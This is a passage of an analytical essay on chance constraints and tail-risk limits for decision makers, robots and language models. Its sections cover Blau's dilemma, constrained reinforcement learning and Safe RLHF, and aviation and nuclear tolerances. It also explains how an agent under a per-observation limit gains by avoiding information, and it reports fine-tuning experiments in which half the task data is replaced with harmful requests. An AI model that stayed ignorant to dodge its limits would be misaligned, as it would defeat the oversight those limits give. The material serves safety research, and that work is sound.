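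A fixed penalty never has this effect. If each violation carries a penalty of 100, the act is worth 10 − 4 = 6 without the information and 9.6 with it, so the information is worth 3.6 to the agent. Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, give the general proof for an agent that minimises its expected loss. The expected loss from any one action is a straight line when plotted against the agent's probability of failure. The agent always picks the lowest line, and the lower edge of a set of straight lines can bend only downwards. Information spreads the agent's probability out to either side without changing its average, which on such a curve can lower the average loss but never raise it. This is because an agent that learns something can always do what it would have done anyway, a guarantee that is lost when a limit applies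 again after each observation.

Pozzi and colleagues consider managers of bridges and buildings, whom the law may require to make repairs if the probability of failure is too high. In an example with invented figures, a repair costs £1 million, a collapse costs the manager £5 million, and the law requires a repair if the probability of collapse is above 5 per cent. At 4 per cent, she does nothing and expects to lose £200,000. A free inspection would change her estimate to either 2 or 6 per cent, with equal probability. At 2 per cent she would expect to lose £100,000, and at 6 per cent she would have to spend £1 million, so her expected loss with the inspection is £550,000. She would therefore pay up to £350,000 to avoid the inspection.

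The same rule can make her pay far too much for a trivial inspection. If her estimate is 5.1 per cent, she has to repair. She would learn very little about the bridge from an inspection that moves the estimate to either 4.9 or 5.3 per cent, but she would pay £377,500 for it because half the time it lets her skip the repair. Without the legal limit, the inspection would be worth nothing to her, since she would not repair the bridge either way.

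People do avoid information in this way. Pozzi and colleagues cite an environmental clean-up project that took few field samples, to reduce the risk of contradicting a computer model that predicted success. They also point to the legal difference between negligence, a failure to take due care, and recklessness, which involves knowing the risk. Recklessness usually carries the heavier penalty, so somebody can benefit legally from not finding out about a risk. The 2021 paper *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* extends the problem to assets that a manager inspects and maintains over time.

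### Limiting the plan instead

A designer can remove the incentive by applying the limit once, to the whole plan. The agent then decides in advance what it will do after each possible piece of news. One plan is to act whatever the news is. The total chance of a violation under this plan is 4 per cent, which is within the limit. The agent gains 10, so the free information no longer makes it worse off.

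But under this plan, in 4 cases out of 100, the agent learns that the act is a violation and does it anyway. The plan allows this because the act would have been harmless in the other 96. A robot that worked this way could see a pedestrian in its path and keep going because the road is usually empty. Few people who wanted a ban would accept that, and they would be right to object, since an empty road in other cases does not protect this pedestrian.

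A second limit that applies after each observation, such as a ban on acting when the known risk is above 50 per cent, would save the pedestrian. But it would also bring back the gain of 9.6 and the reason to stay ignorant.

A limit that applies after each observation can also become impossible to meet because of what the agent learns. For example, a robot limited to a 5 per cent chance of hitting someone may start down a hill with a 4 per cent chance that its brakes are faulty. If it finds halfway down that they are faulty, every option may exceed the limit, even though its plan met the limit at the top of the hill.

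### The dispute in operations research

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave the first well-known example of the problem. His decision maker puts a negative value on a sample of information and an even lower value on perfect information. For an unconstrained maximiser, neither value can be negative, and perfect information is worth at least as much as any sample. The 4 per cent act produces the same ordering as Blau's example. Suppose a test detects half of the violations and never gives a false alarm. It raises the alarm 2 per cent of the time, and after a clear result the remaining risk is about 2 per cent, so the agent goes ahead. The agent's expected gain with the test is 9.8, so the test is worth −0.2 to it, and perfect information is worth −0.4.

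Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance-constrained programming, replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975) that Blau had hinted at many of his wider objections without developing them. Hogan, Morris and Thompson criticised the whole method in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981). They compared it with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the decision maker can correct an earlier decision, at a cost, after the uncertainty is resolved. Building on a distinction by Garstka, they argued that two models can be mathematically equivalent without being economically equivalent, and called chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper answered in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983) that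 their critics had contrived an example and analysed it wrongly.

*On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (LaValle, 1986) compared the best results that such programs can achieve under different assumptions about information. Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) had introduced a utility function under which information behaves normally. LaValle replied in 1987 that the problem that uses this utility function isn't equivalent to the one that uses the limit, so it can't refute Blau's example. Jagannathan countered in *Response* (1987) that LaValle had relied on a misstated result. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) reviewed the exchange and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

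Charnes and Cooper may have been right about the example they criticised, but the case of the 4 per cent act doesn't depend on that example. It needs only two options and a limit that applies again after the news. LaValle's objection also applies to the figures above. A penalty of 100 makes the agent value information, but the agent would then also accept a 10 per cent risk for a gain of 1,000, which the 5 per cent limit forbids.

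### Remedies and their price

One remedy is to use the limit only to choose a penalty. The designer finds the λ at which the agent just meets the tolerance in some reference problem, then drops the limit and keeps λ fixed as information arrives. Cost-risk analysis in climate economics is a method of this kind. It takes a chance constraint, such as a 65 per cent probability of keeping warming below 2°C, and replaces it with a penalty on risk inside a utility-maximising model. University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) describes work in which Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz updated the climate part of their model and found that the penalty and the target then led to nearly the same outcomes. One would expect this from the Lagrangian when the penalty matches the target, but the two may no longer agree after new evidence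 about the climate.

Avakumović and Blanz also tried to separate the harms that the penalty represents. They added an explicit estimate of damage to agriculture, labour productivity and health, and found that it explained 58 per cent of the risk that the 2°C target captures. The penalty then has to cover only unquantified harms.

A fixed penalty does not cap the risk of a violation. If it also doesn't depend on severity, then once a violation is unavoidable, the agent incurs the same penalty λ whatever it does next and has no reason to limit the damage. The penalty should therefore grow with the severity of the harm, for instance with the speed at which a robot hits somebody.

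Pozzi and colleagues discuss keeping the limit and adding incentives or penalties. In the bridge example, a £15 million fine for a collapse would raise the manager's own loss to £20 million, and she would choose to repair at exactly the 5 per cent the law requires. The inspection she would have paid £350,000 to avoid would now be worth £100,000 to her, and the trivial one only £10,000. This works because the fine makes her interests match the limit. A regulator who knew the right fine could arguably do without the limit, but the limit still protects the public if the manager is insolvent or the fine is too low.

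Making inspections compulsory removes the choice to stay ignorant, but someone must then decide which information an agent has to collect. An AI system or a company can still avoid information in many ways if it can choose where to look.

### Caps on CVaR

A cap on CVaR also hides a penalty, which falls on the part of the loss Z above a cut-off. Fix t, the cut-off in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, at its value for the best permitted policy. The cap is then a limit on an average, and Lagrange's method gives an agent that maximises the expected value of

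U − (λ/α) × max(Z − t, 0).

Both λ and t can change from one problem to the next, so a fixed cap doesn't express a fixed set of values either.

Independence fails here as well, and in a way that can make randomising worse. Suppose the cap is 1 and the tail fraction is 5 per cent. One option causes a loss of 1 for certain, and another causes a loss of 2 with a probability of 2.5 per cent. Each has a CVaR of 1 and passes. A coin toss between them causes a loss of 2 in 1.25 per cent of cases and a loss of 1 in 50 per cent, so the worst 5 per cent averages

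(0.0125 × 2 + 0.0375 × 1) / 0.05 = 1.25,

and the coin toss fails. A chance constraint never forbids a coin toss between two permitted options, because the risk of the mixture always lies between the two separate risks.

CVaR caps can also give an agent a reason to avoid information. At its fast setting, the robot has a 1 per cent chance of a collision with a loss of 100, which gives a CVaR of 20, so a cap of 25 permits it. Suppose all these collisions happen on the one day in five when the road is icy, so the chance on those days is 5 per cent. A robot that never checks the road can drive fast every day, but one that checks each morning has to slow down on icy days, when its CVaR at the fast setting is 100. Applying the cap to the plan as a whole would remove this reason not to check, but would also let the robot drive fast on days when it knows the road is icy.

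## How are the limits enforced in robots and learned systems, and do they hold?

A robot must choose its path before it knows how anyone around it will move, so its planner needs to turn a chance constraint into something it can calculate in advance. The planner can use a safety margin if the uncertainty's distribution has a known shape, and samples otherwise.

### Margins and samples

Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a pedestrian. The actual distance will differ from the planned one by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. A normal variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean in 1 per cent of cases, so a 1 per cent tolerance requires a planned distance of

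0.5 + 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.733 metres.

The random constraint is now an ordinary one in which the planner treats the pedestrian as slightly wider than she is. A CVaR limit at the same level uses 2.67 standard deviations, which gives 0.767 metres. A tolerance of one in a million uses 4.75 standard deviations, which gives 0.975 metres.

These margins are only as good as the error model, and if it underestimates the error, a robot with a stricter tolerance exceeds it by a larger factor. If the standard deviation is really 0.15 metres, a robot that plans for 0.733 metres comes too close on 6 per cent of occasions, six times its tolerance. One that plans for 0.975 metres comes too close on about 0.08 per cent of occasions, more than 700 times its tolerance of one in a million.

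When no formula describes the uncertainty, the planner can draw samples of what might happen. Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, require a design to comply in every sampled scenario. Suppose the only adjustable number is the robot's clearance, and the planner picks the smallest value that complies in all N scenarios. That choice breaks a 1 per cent limit only if none of the scenarios came from the worst 1 per cent of cases. The probability of this is 0.99 to the power N, which is just under 5 per cent with 299 scenarios. Reaching the same probability for a limit of one in a million would take about three million scenarios. Plans with more adjustable numbers need more scenarios, because the planner can fit them more closely to the particular sample.

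Requiring compliance in every scenario can be too cautious. With 1,000 scenarios and a tolerance of 1 per cent, the planner could let ten fail, but it would have to choose among about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten. A CVaR constraint avoids that choice by requiring only that the excess F, averaged over the ten worst scenarios, be at most zero. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula turns this into simple inequalities, one or two per scenario, that standard solvers can handle.

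*STEP* (Fan, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) presents a CVaR planner for robots on rough ground. The robot maps the terrain and gives each patch a hazard score for risks such as tipping over, slipping and collision, with an estimate of the score's uncertainty. The planner treats the scores as normally distributed, calculates their CVaR and looks for a path that keeps it low. In simulation, averaging over a smaller tail led to longer but statistically safer paths. The team also ran the planner on wheeled and legged robots at sites including an abandoned subway and a lava tube. These field runs are good evidence that a robot can calculate tail risk quickly enough to navigate by it. They are much weaker evidence about whether a limit holds, because the designers chose how to score the terrain and a few expeditions can't establish how often a robot falls.

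### Learning under a limit

An agent that learns by trial and error may have no error model, but it can learn from a record of its runs. Policy-gradient methods use that record to make the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) combines these methods with Lagrange's method. For a cap on CVaR, the algorithm scores each run by its utility minus the penalty on losses above the cut-off t, and adjusts the cut-off, the policy and the penalty at different speeds. The cut-off t moves fastest, rising while more than a fraction α of runs have losses above it and falling otherwise. The policy moves more slowly, towards higher scores. The penalty λ moves slowest, rising while the estimated CVaR is over the cap and falling while it is under. Chance constraints work the same way, but without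 the cut-off. The paper proves that the algorithms converge to a locally optimal policy, and tests them on a problem of deciding when to stop and on online marketing.

Convergence describes only the end of training. λ rises only after runs have broken the limit, so the agent can exceed the limit for much of its training. That does no harm in a simulator, but a robot learning on a real street could hit people.

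Dai, Pan and colleagues brought the same technique to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to score well with it. Safe RLHF adds a cost model that scores harmfulness, and caps the average cost. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object that the Lagrangian guarantee holds only on average over training. They keep λ fixed and penalise only the amount by which the average cost exceeds the cap.

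To see why their theorem holds, suppose helpfulness scores lie between 0 and R, and some policy meets the cap. Exceeding the cap by an amount e incurs a penalty of λ × e and can gain at most R, so the best policy exceeds it by no more than R/λ. But Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ and never calculate R, so the theorem gives no useful figure for the models they trained. Human evaluators preferred those models' answers in about 60 per cent of comparisons, which is evidence that the answers improved, but not that the models met the cap. The cap also applies only "in expectation (not per-sample)", so meeting it gives little assurance against rare, severe answers.

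Rare failures are also hard to train against, because the learner hardly ever encounters them. If the tail is the worst 1 per cent of runs, a batch of 100 contains only about one run from the tail. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that ordinary training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it. As the model improves, it therefore learns less about its remaining faults. To address this, they train a second model to find bad outputs that the first is still fairly likely to produce, and use these to lower the first model's probability of producing them.

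Zhao and colleagues illustrated this with a small language model (DistilGPT2), a single prompt and answers of at most two tokens (words or parts of words). With answers that short, they could calculate the exact probability that an output contained a word from a list made up mostly of swear words. Ordinary training cut this probability quickly and then stalled, while the new method kept reducing it at nearly the same average reward. But they set no tolerance, so the method lowered the probability of bad outputs without putting a limit on it.

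### A chance constraint on fine-tuning

Entesari and Fazlyab set a tolerance for the share of safety examples that fine-tuning may damage. They used Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first aligned each model by training it on 5,000 prompts with safe replies. They then trained it on 1,000 examples for a new task, after replacing half of those examples with harmful requests and replies. The tasks were judging whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

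The damage Δ to a safety example is the fall in the log-probability of its safe reply relative to the aligned model. The limit allows Δ to exceed 0.1 on at most 5 per cent of the safety examples. A fall of 0.1 makes a reply about 10 per cent less likely.

Training can't use this share directly. Gradient methods follow slopes, and a count of examples over a threshold is flat except where it jumps. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a smoother upper bound, and in their experiments they use the ramp

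max(1 + 10 × (Δ − 0.1), 0).

This is Nemirovski and Shapiro's bent line with a fixed slope, so if its average over the examples is at most 0.05, no more than 5 per cent of the examples exceed the threshold.

With these settings, 1 + 10 × (Δ − 0.1) equals 10Δ, so the average damage, counting any improvement as zero, must be at most 0.005. Markov's inequality converts this limit on an average into a limit on a probability. The method therefore aims at a chance constraint, but its main experiments enforce a very strict limit on an average. One useful difference from an ordinary average limit is that improvements on some examples can't make up for damage to others.

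Next comes the corrected gradient. Let g be the average of the ramp minus 0.05, so that the model complies when g is at most 0. Ordinary training moves the model's parameters in the direction −∇L, which reduces the task error L fastest. The new method allows a direction d only if

∇g · d ≤ −κ × g,

where ∇g · d is the rate at which g changes in that direction and κ is a positive constant. A model well inside the limit may move towards it, a model at the limit may not cross it, and a model outside must move back. If the ordinary direction meets the condition, the method leaves it alone. Otherwise it uses

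d = −∇L − λ∇g,

with the smallest λ that meets the condition. The experiments set κ to one divided by the step size, which means that each step should end within the limit, to a first approximation.

This λ responds before a step breaks the limit, unlike the λ of Chow and colleagues. Entesari and Fazlyab compared the corrected gradient with a gradually adjusted λ on Qwen-3.5-4B. They measured the share of 700 new harmful prompts for which a separate moderation model rated the reply as harmful with a probability above 0.4. On GSM8K, the share was 0.303 with the corrected gradient and 0.380 with the gradual λ. On SST-2, the gradual λ did slightly better, at 0.311 against 0.317.

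The guarantee of staying within the limit assumes exact values of g and its slope. In training, the method estimates both from ten safety examples at a time, and 5 per cent of ten is half an example. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that sampling noise can cause violations and suggest tightening the limit by a small buffer. The extra calculation also roughly doubles the time per step.

The main results for GSM8K are below, with the harmful score first and the accuracy second.

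| Model | Aligned | After plain fine-tuning | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.350 / 0.170 | 0.637 / 0.633 | 0.360 / 0.267 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.546 / 0.250 | 0.681 / 0.300 | 0.548 / 0.325 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.786 / 0.175 | 0.894 / 0.355 | 0.794 / 0.268 |

The limited models stay close to the aligned ones in harmfulness and become better at mathematics. For Qwen-3.5-4B, however, the limited model reaches an accuracy of only 0.267, compared with 0.633 for plain fine-tuning and 0.280 for the original model before any alignment. Two rival defences, SafeLoRA and AsFT, keep the harmful score equally low but reach an accuracy of only about 0.14. The 0.267 is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.110, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

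The limit reduces accuracy only slightly on the two easier tasks. On SST-2, Qwen-3.5-4B reached an accuracy of 0.957 with the limit and 0.973 without it, and its harmful score was 0.340 with the limit and 0.546 without it. Raising the share of harmful training data from 5 to 50 per cent increased the harmful score from 0.311 to 0.340 with the limit, and from 0.425 to 0.546 without it.

### Why 5 per cent can coexist with 36 per cent

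A tolerance of 5 per cent and a harmful score of 0.360 are compatible because they measure different events. The tolerance applies to violations, each of which is a marked fall in the probability of a particular safe reply to one of 5,000 fixed prompts. The harmful score counts harmful replies that the model writes to other prompts. Meeting the limit doesn't make a model safe, because the limit only restricts how much fine-tuning can worsen it. Even before fine-tuning, the aligned model gives harmful replies to 35 per cent of the test prompts, although its damage on every safety example is zero by definition.

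Adjusting the tolerance does not control harmful replies either. When Entesari and Fazlyab varied it from 1 to 20 per cent on SST-2, the harmful score stayed between 0.300 and 0.320 and showed no trend.

The gap is clearer when the starting model is safer. Entesari and Fazlyab used another alignment method, Antibody, to produce a version of Qwen-3.5-4B with a harmful score of only 0.204. Fine-tuning on SST-2 raised the score to 0.378 with the limit in force, compared with 0.273 under Antibody's own defence. They suggest that the probabilities of the fixed replies don't capture all the safety that Antibody adds, and that a better model may need a smaller damage threshold, which they did not try. Either way, it would have been a serious mistake to read the 5 per cent as a guarantee of the model's behaviour.

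Entesari and Fazlyab don't report the share of safety examples on which the damage exceeded 0.1, so we can't tell whether their 5 per cent limit held. Their experiments are good evidence that the method reduces harm from poisoned data.

### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

A chance constraint needs a threshold, and CVaR needs a tail fraction. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from first-order stochastic dominance, which needs neither. Under this condition, a model's cost distribution is better than a reference model's if, for every level z, the chance of a cost above z is no higher. The model's average cost, VaR and CVaR are then also no higher, whatever the tail fraction.

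Exact dominance is hard to achieve in training, so Chittepu and colleagues use a weaker requirement. They compare the two models' costs at each percentile and add up the improvements, counting zero wherever the new model is worse. The total must be at least 10 on the cost model's scale.

Because the total ignores deterioration, it can hide a worse tail. Suppose costs fall by 12 at the best 90 per cent of percentiles and rise by 100 at the worst 10 per cent. The weighted improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the new model passes. Even its average cost has fallen slightly, by 0.8. Putting all the weight on the worst 10 per cent would reveal the problem, since the improvement there is zero. With CVaR weights, the guarantee is

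CVaR(new) ≤ CVaR(reference) − 10 + deterioration in the tail.

The full reduction of 10 therefore follows only if the last term is zero. Chittepu and colleagues say that it typically approaches zero late in training, but the constraint does not require this. As in the fine-tuning experiments, the guarantee is also relative to the reference model, so if that model has a very bad tail, the new model's tail can be better but still bad.

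They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, using several sets of weights on the cost distribution. According to their cost model, 55 per cent of the reference model's answers were safe, compared with 93 per cent after Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost. CVaR weights raised this to 97 per cent. Equal weights gave 92 per cent and weights concentrated at the VaR gave 88 per cent, though both figures varied considerably between runs. So constraining the distribution was not enough to improve on Safe RLHF, and the gain depended on how the weights were spread across it.

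The CVaR version had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, as one might expect from a method that targets only the tail. A model trained to predict people's preferences also rated the CVaR version's answers as less helpful. The published cost differences use weights on a different scale, so they show which model has the lower tail cost but not whether the CVaR version achieved the required improvement of 10.

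The cost model that scored these answers had also guided the training, and such models make mistakes. Pandit and colleagues cite a reply that refused to help somebody get into government databases, calling the method "dangerous and unethical". Safe RLHF's cost model scored this refusal as unsafe, apparently because of its wording. Chittepu and colleagues ran a more independent test, in which GPT-4o-mini compared answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training. The CVaR version beat Safe RLHF on 28.6 per cent of prompts, lost on 24.9 per cent and tied on the rest. This difference is well within the variation between runs.

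### A dial for caution

How strict a tail measure is and how much it helps both depend on α, and the right value for a medical assistant may be wrong for a writing tool. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes α as an input, so users can choose the level of caution. For each prompt, training maximises the average reward over the worst fraction α of replies. A small extra network predicts the cut-off t for each prompt and each α, so the method can use Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula without sorting the replies.

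They trained a very small model, Pythia-70M, at tail fractions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested it at the values in between. On a safety task, the score was the negative of a harmfulness cost, so higher was better. At a tail fraction of 0.2, the adjustable model scored 8.54, almost the same as the 8.58 of a model trained specifically for that value. A model trained only at 0.9 scored 5.57, and the untrained model scored 0.98 when told how cautious to be.

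These figures are good evidence that one model can replace several, but they don't show a limit being met, because Liu and colleagues maximise the CVaR of the reward without setting a cap. They prove that, under some assumptions, the model comes close to the best attainable value at tail fractions between those it trained on. If the best attainable value is poor, the model satisfies the theorem and still behaves badly. The method also averages the CVaR over prompts, so many prompts with harmless replies can mask a few with terrible ones. And the smallest tail used in training was 10 per cent, whereas a ban is usually meant to prevent one-in-a-million failures.

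### Testing a question before answering it

Without changing the model, a system can also refuse to answer when the risk of a violation is too high. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, applies a chance constraint to each question separately, where a violation is an invalid answer, such as one with made-up facts. Since a language model picks its words partly at random, the same question can produce a valid answer one time and an invalid one the next.

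Filtering by the model's confidence doesn't solve this. If a model gives invalid answers 10 per cent of the time and is equally confident in all its answers, any confidence threshold lets through either everything or nothing. Mohandas has the system answer the same question repeatedly, while an automatic verifier marks each answer as valid or invalid. After n answers, the true probability of an invalid one should lie within

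r = √( ln(2 × log₂(2n) / 0.05) / (2n) )

of the observed share, with 95 per cent confidence. The formula allows for the system checking after every answer and stopping when it likes. If the observed share plus r is within the tolerance, the system generates one more answer and gives it to the user. If the share minus r is above the tolerance, it declines. It also declines if it has reached no conclusion after 40 answers.

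This experiment comes closest to testing the limit itself. It used Llama-3.3-70B with a tolerance of 40 per cent, which is far too loose to resemble a ban. Mohandas reports that the system accepted all of the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. It needed an average of 9.3 answers for the easy questions and 6.1 for the hard ones.

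Those averages are too low for the published formula. Even if every answer is valid, r doesn't fall to 0.4 until the seventeenth answer. If every answer is invalid, the system needs at least seven answers before it can reject the question. The experiment must therefore have used a different calculation from the published one, and the 95 per cent guarantee doesn't cover the reported results until somebody explains the difference.

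The guarantee would in any case cover only whether an answer passes the verifier's check, and the verifier may be wrong. The system also gives the user a fresh answer, with up to a 40 per cent chance of failing that check, even though it could have returned one that had already passed. Smaller tolerances require many more answers. At 1 per cent, the formula would require about 32,000 valid answers in a row to a single question before the system could give one to the user.

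## How should the tolerance be set?

A tolerance consists of a number and a unit, and the unit can matter more. Suppose the delivery robot makes 10,000 half-hour trips a year, with one steering decision every second, and its owner announces a tolerance of one in a million without naming a unit. If the robot uses the whole tolerance every time and the risks are independent, its chance of hitting somebody at least once in a year is

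1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ,

where n is the number of units in the year. As long as nδ is small, this is very close to nδ.

| One in a million per | Units in a year | Chance of hitting somebody in a year |
|---|---|---|
| steering decision | 18 million | almost certain |
| trip | 10,000 | 1 per cent |
| hour | 5,000 | 0.5 per cent |
| year | 1 | 0.0001 per cent |

Dividing an annual tolerance by n gives the tolerance for each trip, hour or decision. An annual tolerance of 1 per cent works out to about one in a million per trip, one in 500,000 per hour and one in 1.8 billion per steering decision.

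Some units of tolerance are easy to exploit. Under a limit per trip, an owner who splits a delivery round into ten short trips gets ten times the tolerance. Under a limit per hour, a robot that moves slowly gets more tolerance for the same delivery. Aviation statistics are given per flight, per departure and per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours because it says time of exposure relates best to people's lives, but the danger isn't spread evenly over a flight. Guidance in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, from the European aviation regulator EASA, normally divides the probability of a failure on a flight of average length by that length in hours. A landing fault with a probability of four in a billion per flight therefore counts as one in a billion per hour on a four-hour route and four in a billion per hour on a one-hour route.

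### One in a billion per flight hour

The best-known numerical tolerance in engineering applies to airliners. Regulators in Europe and the United States sort failure conditions by severity and set a lower probability limit for each more severe class. The limit is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a failure that may injure passengers, about 10⁻⁷ for one that may kill a few people, and about 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one, which normally destroys the aircraft.

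EASA explains where the last figure came from. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happened about once in a million flight hours, and the aircraft's systems caused about 10 per cent of them. It seemed reasonable to demand that new designs do no worse, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. But nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets that target until somebody has analysed all its systems together. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's own word, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

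10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The American guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces the method to the British authority that certified Concorde in the 1960s.

The weakest step is the assumption that an aircraft has a hundred such conditions. If it has a thousand, and each uses its full allowance, the total is 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is the whole accident rate that the calculation started from. If it has only ten, the limit is ten times stricter than intended. Starting from a historical accident rate is also a value judgement, because the rate people have put up with may not be one they ought to accept.

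The FAA keeps the old values because service experience has shown the resulting safety to be acceptable, not because of how they were derived, and it states that they are not accident-rate goals. Service experience is the much better justification, but it depends on decades of flights and on the other rules that regulators applied at the same time.

One of those rules comes close to an absolute ban because it forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, whatever the failure's probability. A designer can't justify a bolt whose failure would be catastrophic by calculating that it breaks less than once in a billion hours. The FAA allows exceptions only if the failure is physically implausible, or is catastrophic only in conditions that are themselves extremely remote. The rule avoids the problem that makes the robot's ban unworkable because it applies to the design instead of the outcome.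 Every aircraft has some chance of crashing, but engineers can check whether one failure is enough to bring it down. For evacuation slides and emergency lighting, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of setting a failure probability, because it could not define the scenarios that an applicant would have to analyse.

A low average risk per flight hour can also include a few very dangerous flights. Suppose a backup has failed unnoticed on one flight in a thousand, and the main system fails once in a million hours. The average risk of losing both is one in a billion per hour, but on the flights without a working backup it is one in a million. EASA therefore adds two limits for catastrophes that need two failures, one of which can stay hidden for more than one flight. Given a hidden failure, the remaining risk must be at most about one in 100,000 per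 hour. The hidden failures that could combine with any one visible failure must also have a total probability of at most one in a thousand. This puts into practice the approach of limiting the risk of the plan as a whole and, separately, the risk in its worst situations.

### A fraction of the risks people already run

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its tolerance for reactor risk relative to the other risks people face. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000) sets out the objectives it adopted in 1986. For an average person near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. A similar objective limits the risk of fatal cancer from the plant to 0.1 per cent of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. If ordinary accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year,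 the first objective allows an annual risk of one in two million.

Setting the tolerance as a fraction of the existing risk of accidental death doesn't require putting a price on a life, and the public can easily understand the result. The limit also tightens automatically as other accidental risks fall. But a thousand industries with the same allowance could together double everyone's risk of accidental death, so the fraction makes sense only if few other industries are given one.

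The tolerance also depends on which existing risk is used for comparison. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, its advisory committee on reactor safeguards compared nuclear power with coal in 1980. Pollution from a coal plant was thought to kill between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt hours of electricity. The committee proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for a nuclear plant producing the same amount. A limit set at the top of the coal range would have been twenty times higher, and one based on wind farms would presumably have been far lower. Living with coal smoke also doesn't show that people accepted it, since many of them had no choice or didn't know the danger.

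The NRC also uses an engineering objective that is easier to work with, which limits the probability of severe core damage to 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Over forty years, this is about 0.4 per cent for each reactor. In 1980 the committee had doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower figure with high confidence, because earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures were possible. It therefore proposed a separate limit on large releases of radioactive material once the fuel has melted, so that safety would not depend entirely on preventing the melt.

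When a designer sets several limits, the strictest becomes the real tolerance, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. Travers warned, for example, that 10⁻⁴ could be stricter for most plants than the health objectives it was meant to serve. In 1986 the NRC had also proposed that large releases should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Its staff later concluded that this limit would be stricter than the health objectives no matter how they defined a large release, and the NRC stopped work on a definition.

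### Paying for the next improvement

A cost-benefit analysis sets the tolerance at the point where reducing the risk further would cost more than the harm it prevents. The committee's 1980 proposal would have required spending up to $1 million to avert each delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to avert each early death. It gave early deaths in large accidents more weight through a coefficient of 1.2. Used as an exponent, this coefficient makes an accident with 100 early deaths count as 100^1.2, or about 251.

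Suppose an accident that would kill 100 people at once has a probability of one in 100,000 per year, and a new valve would halve that probability for thirty years. On average, the valve would prevent 0.00015 accidents, or 0.015 deaths, a benefit worth $75,000. The exponent's extra weight for large accidents raises that figure to about $188,000. If the valve costs $150,000, the plant has to buy it only if the extra weight is applied.

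Cost-benefit analysis accounts for severity and gives a reason for the number it produces. But if the designer repeats it for every decision, the agent just faces a finite penalty, and a large enough benefit will justify any risk. The tolerance works as a limit only if the designer calculates it once and then keeps it fixed, even when a later case offers a large benefit.

The committee combined both approaches. It paired each upper limit, which no plant was allowed to exceed, with a lower goal to aim for. It also wanted risk to be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), judged by the prices per death averted. British regulators have a similar principle, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In 1998 the committee described the general scheme as having three regions. Above the upper limit, the operator must act immediately. Between the limit and the goal, it should look for improvements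 and weigh their costs. Below the goal, it need do nothing. Travers recommended against writing this into the policy statement, because the NRC's rules on upgrading existing plants already had much the same structure.

ALARA also gives an agent a reason to stay well inside its limit, which a limit alone doesn't. If each violation carries a penalty of 100, the agent will no longer raise its risk from 0.1 to 4.9 per cent for an extra gain of 0.01, because doing so adds 4.8 to its expected penalty. The upper limit still rules out a 10 per cent risk, whatever the gain. The drawback is that somebody must defend both a limit and a penalty, and an operator who estimates its own costs of reducing risk has an obvious reason to exaggerate them.

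### Asking the people at risk

None of these calculations determines who may impose a risk on whom. The NRC's history calls setting such criteria a "predominantly social and political task", which suggests consulting the people who would bear the risk.

Requiring unanimous consent would bring back the absolute ban. If one resident in a town of 10,000 refuses any risk from delivery robots, nobody in the town can use them. A majority vote avoids the veto, but people who order many parcels could then impose a risk on people who mostly walk. Consultation also tends to reach organisations rather than individual residents. Before Travers wrote his paper, his staff held a public workshop. Attendees came from a nuclear industry body, the campaign group Public Citizen, a utility, two state governments, national laboratories and similar institutions. His list includes no residents from near a reactor,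 although the state officials may have spoken for them.

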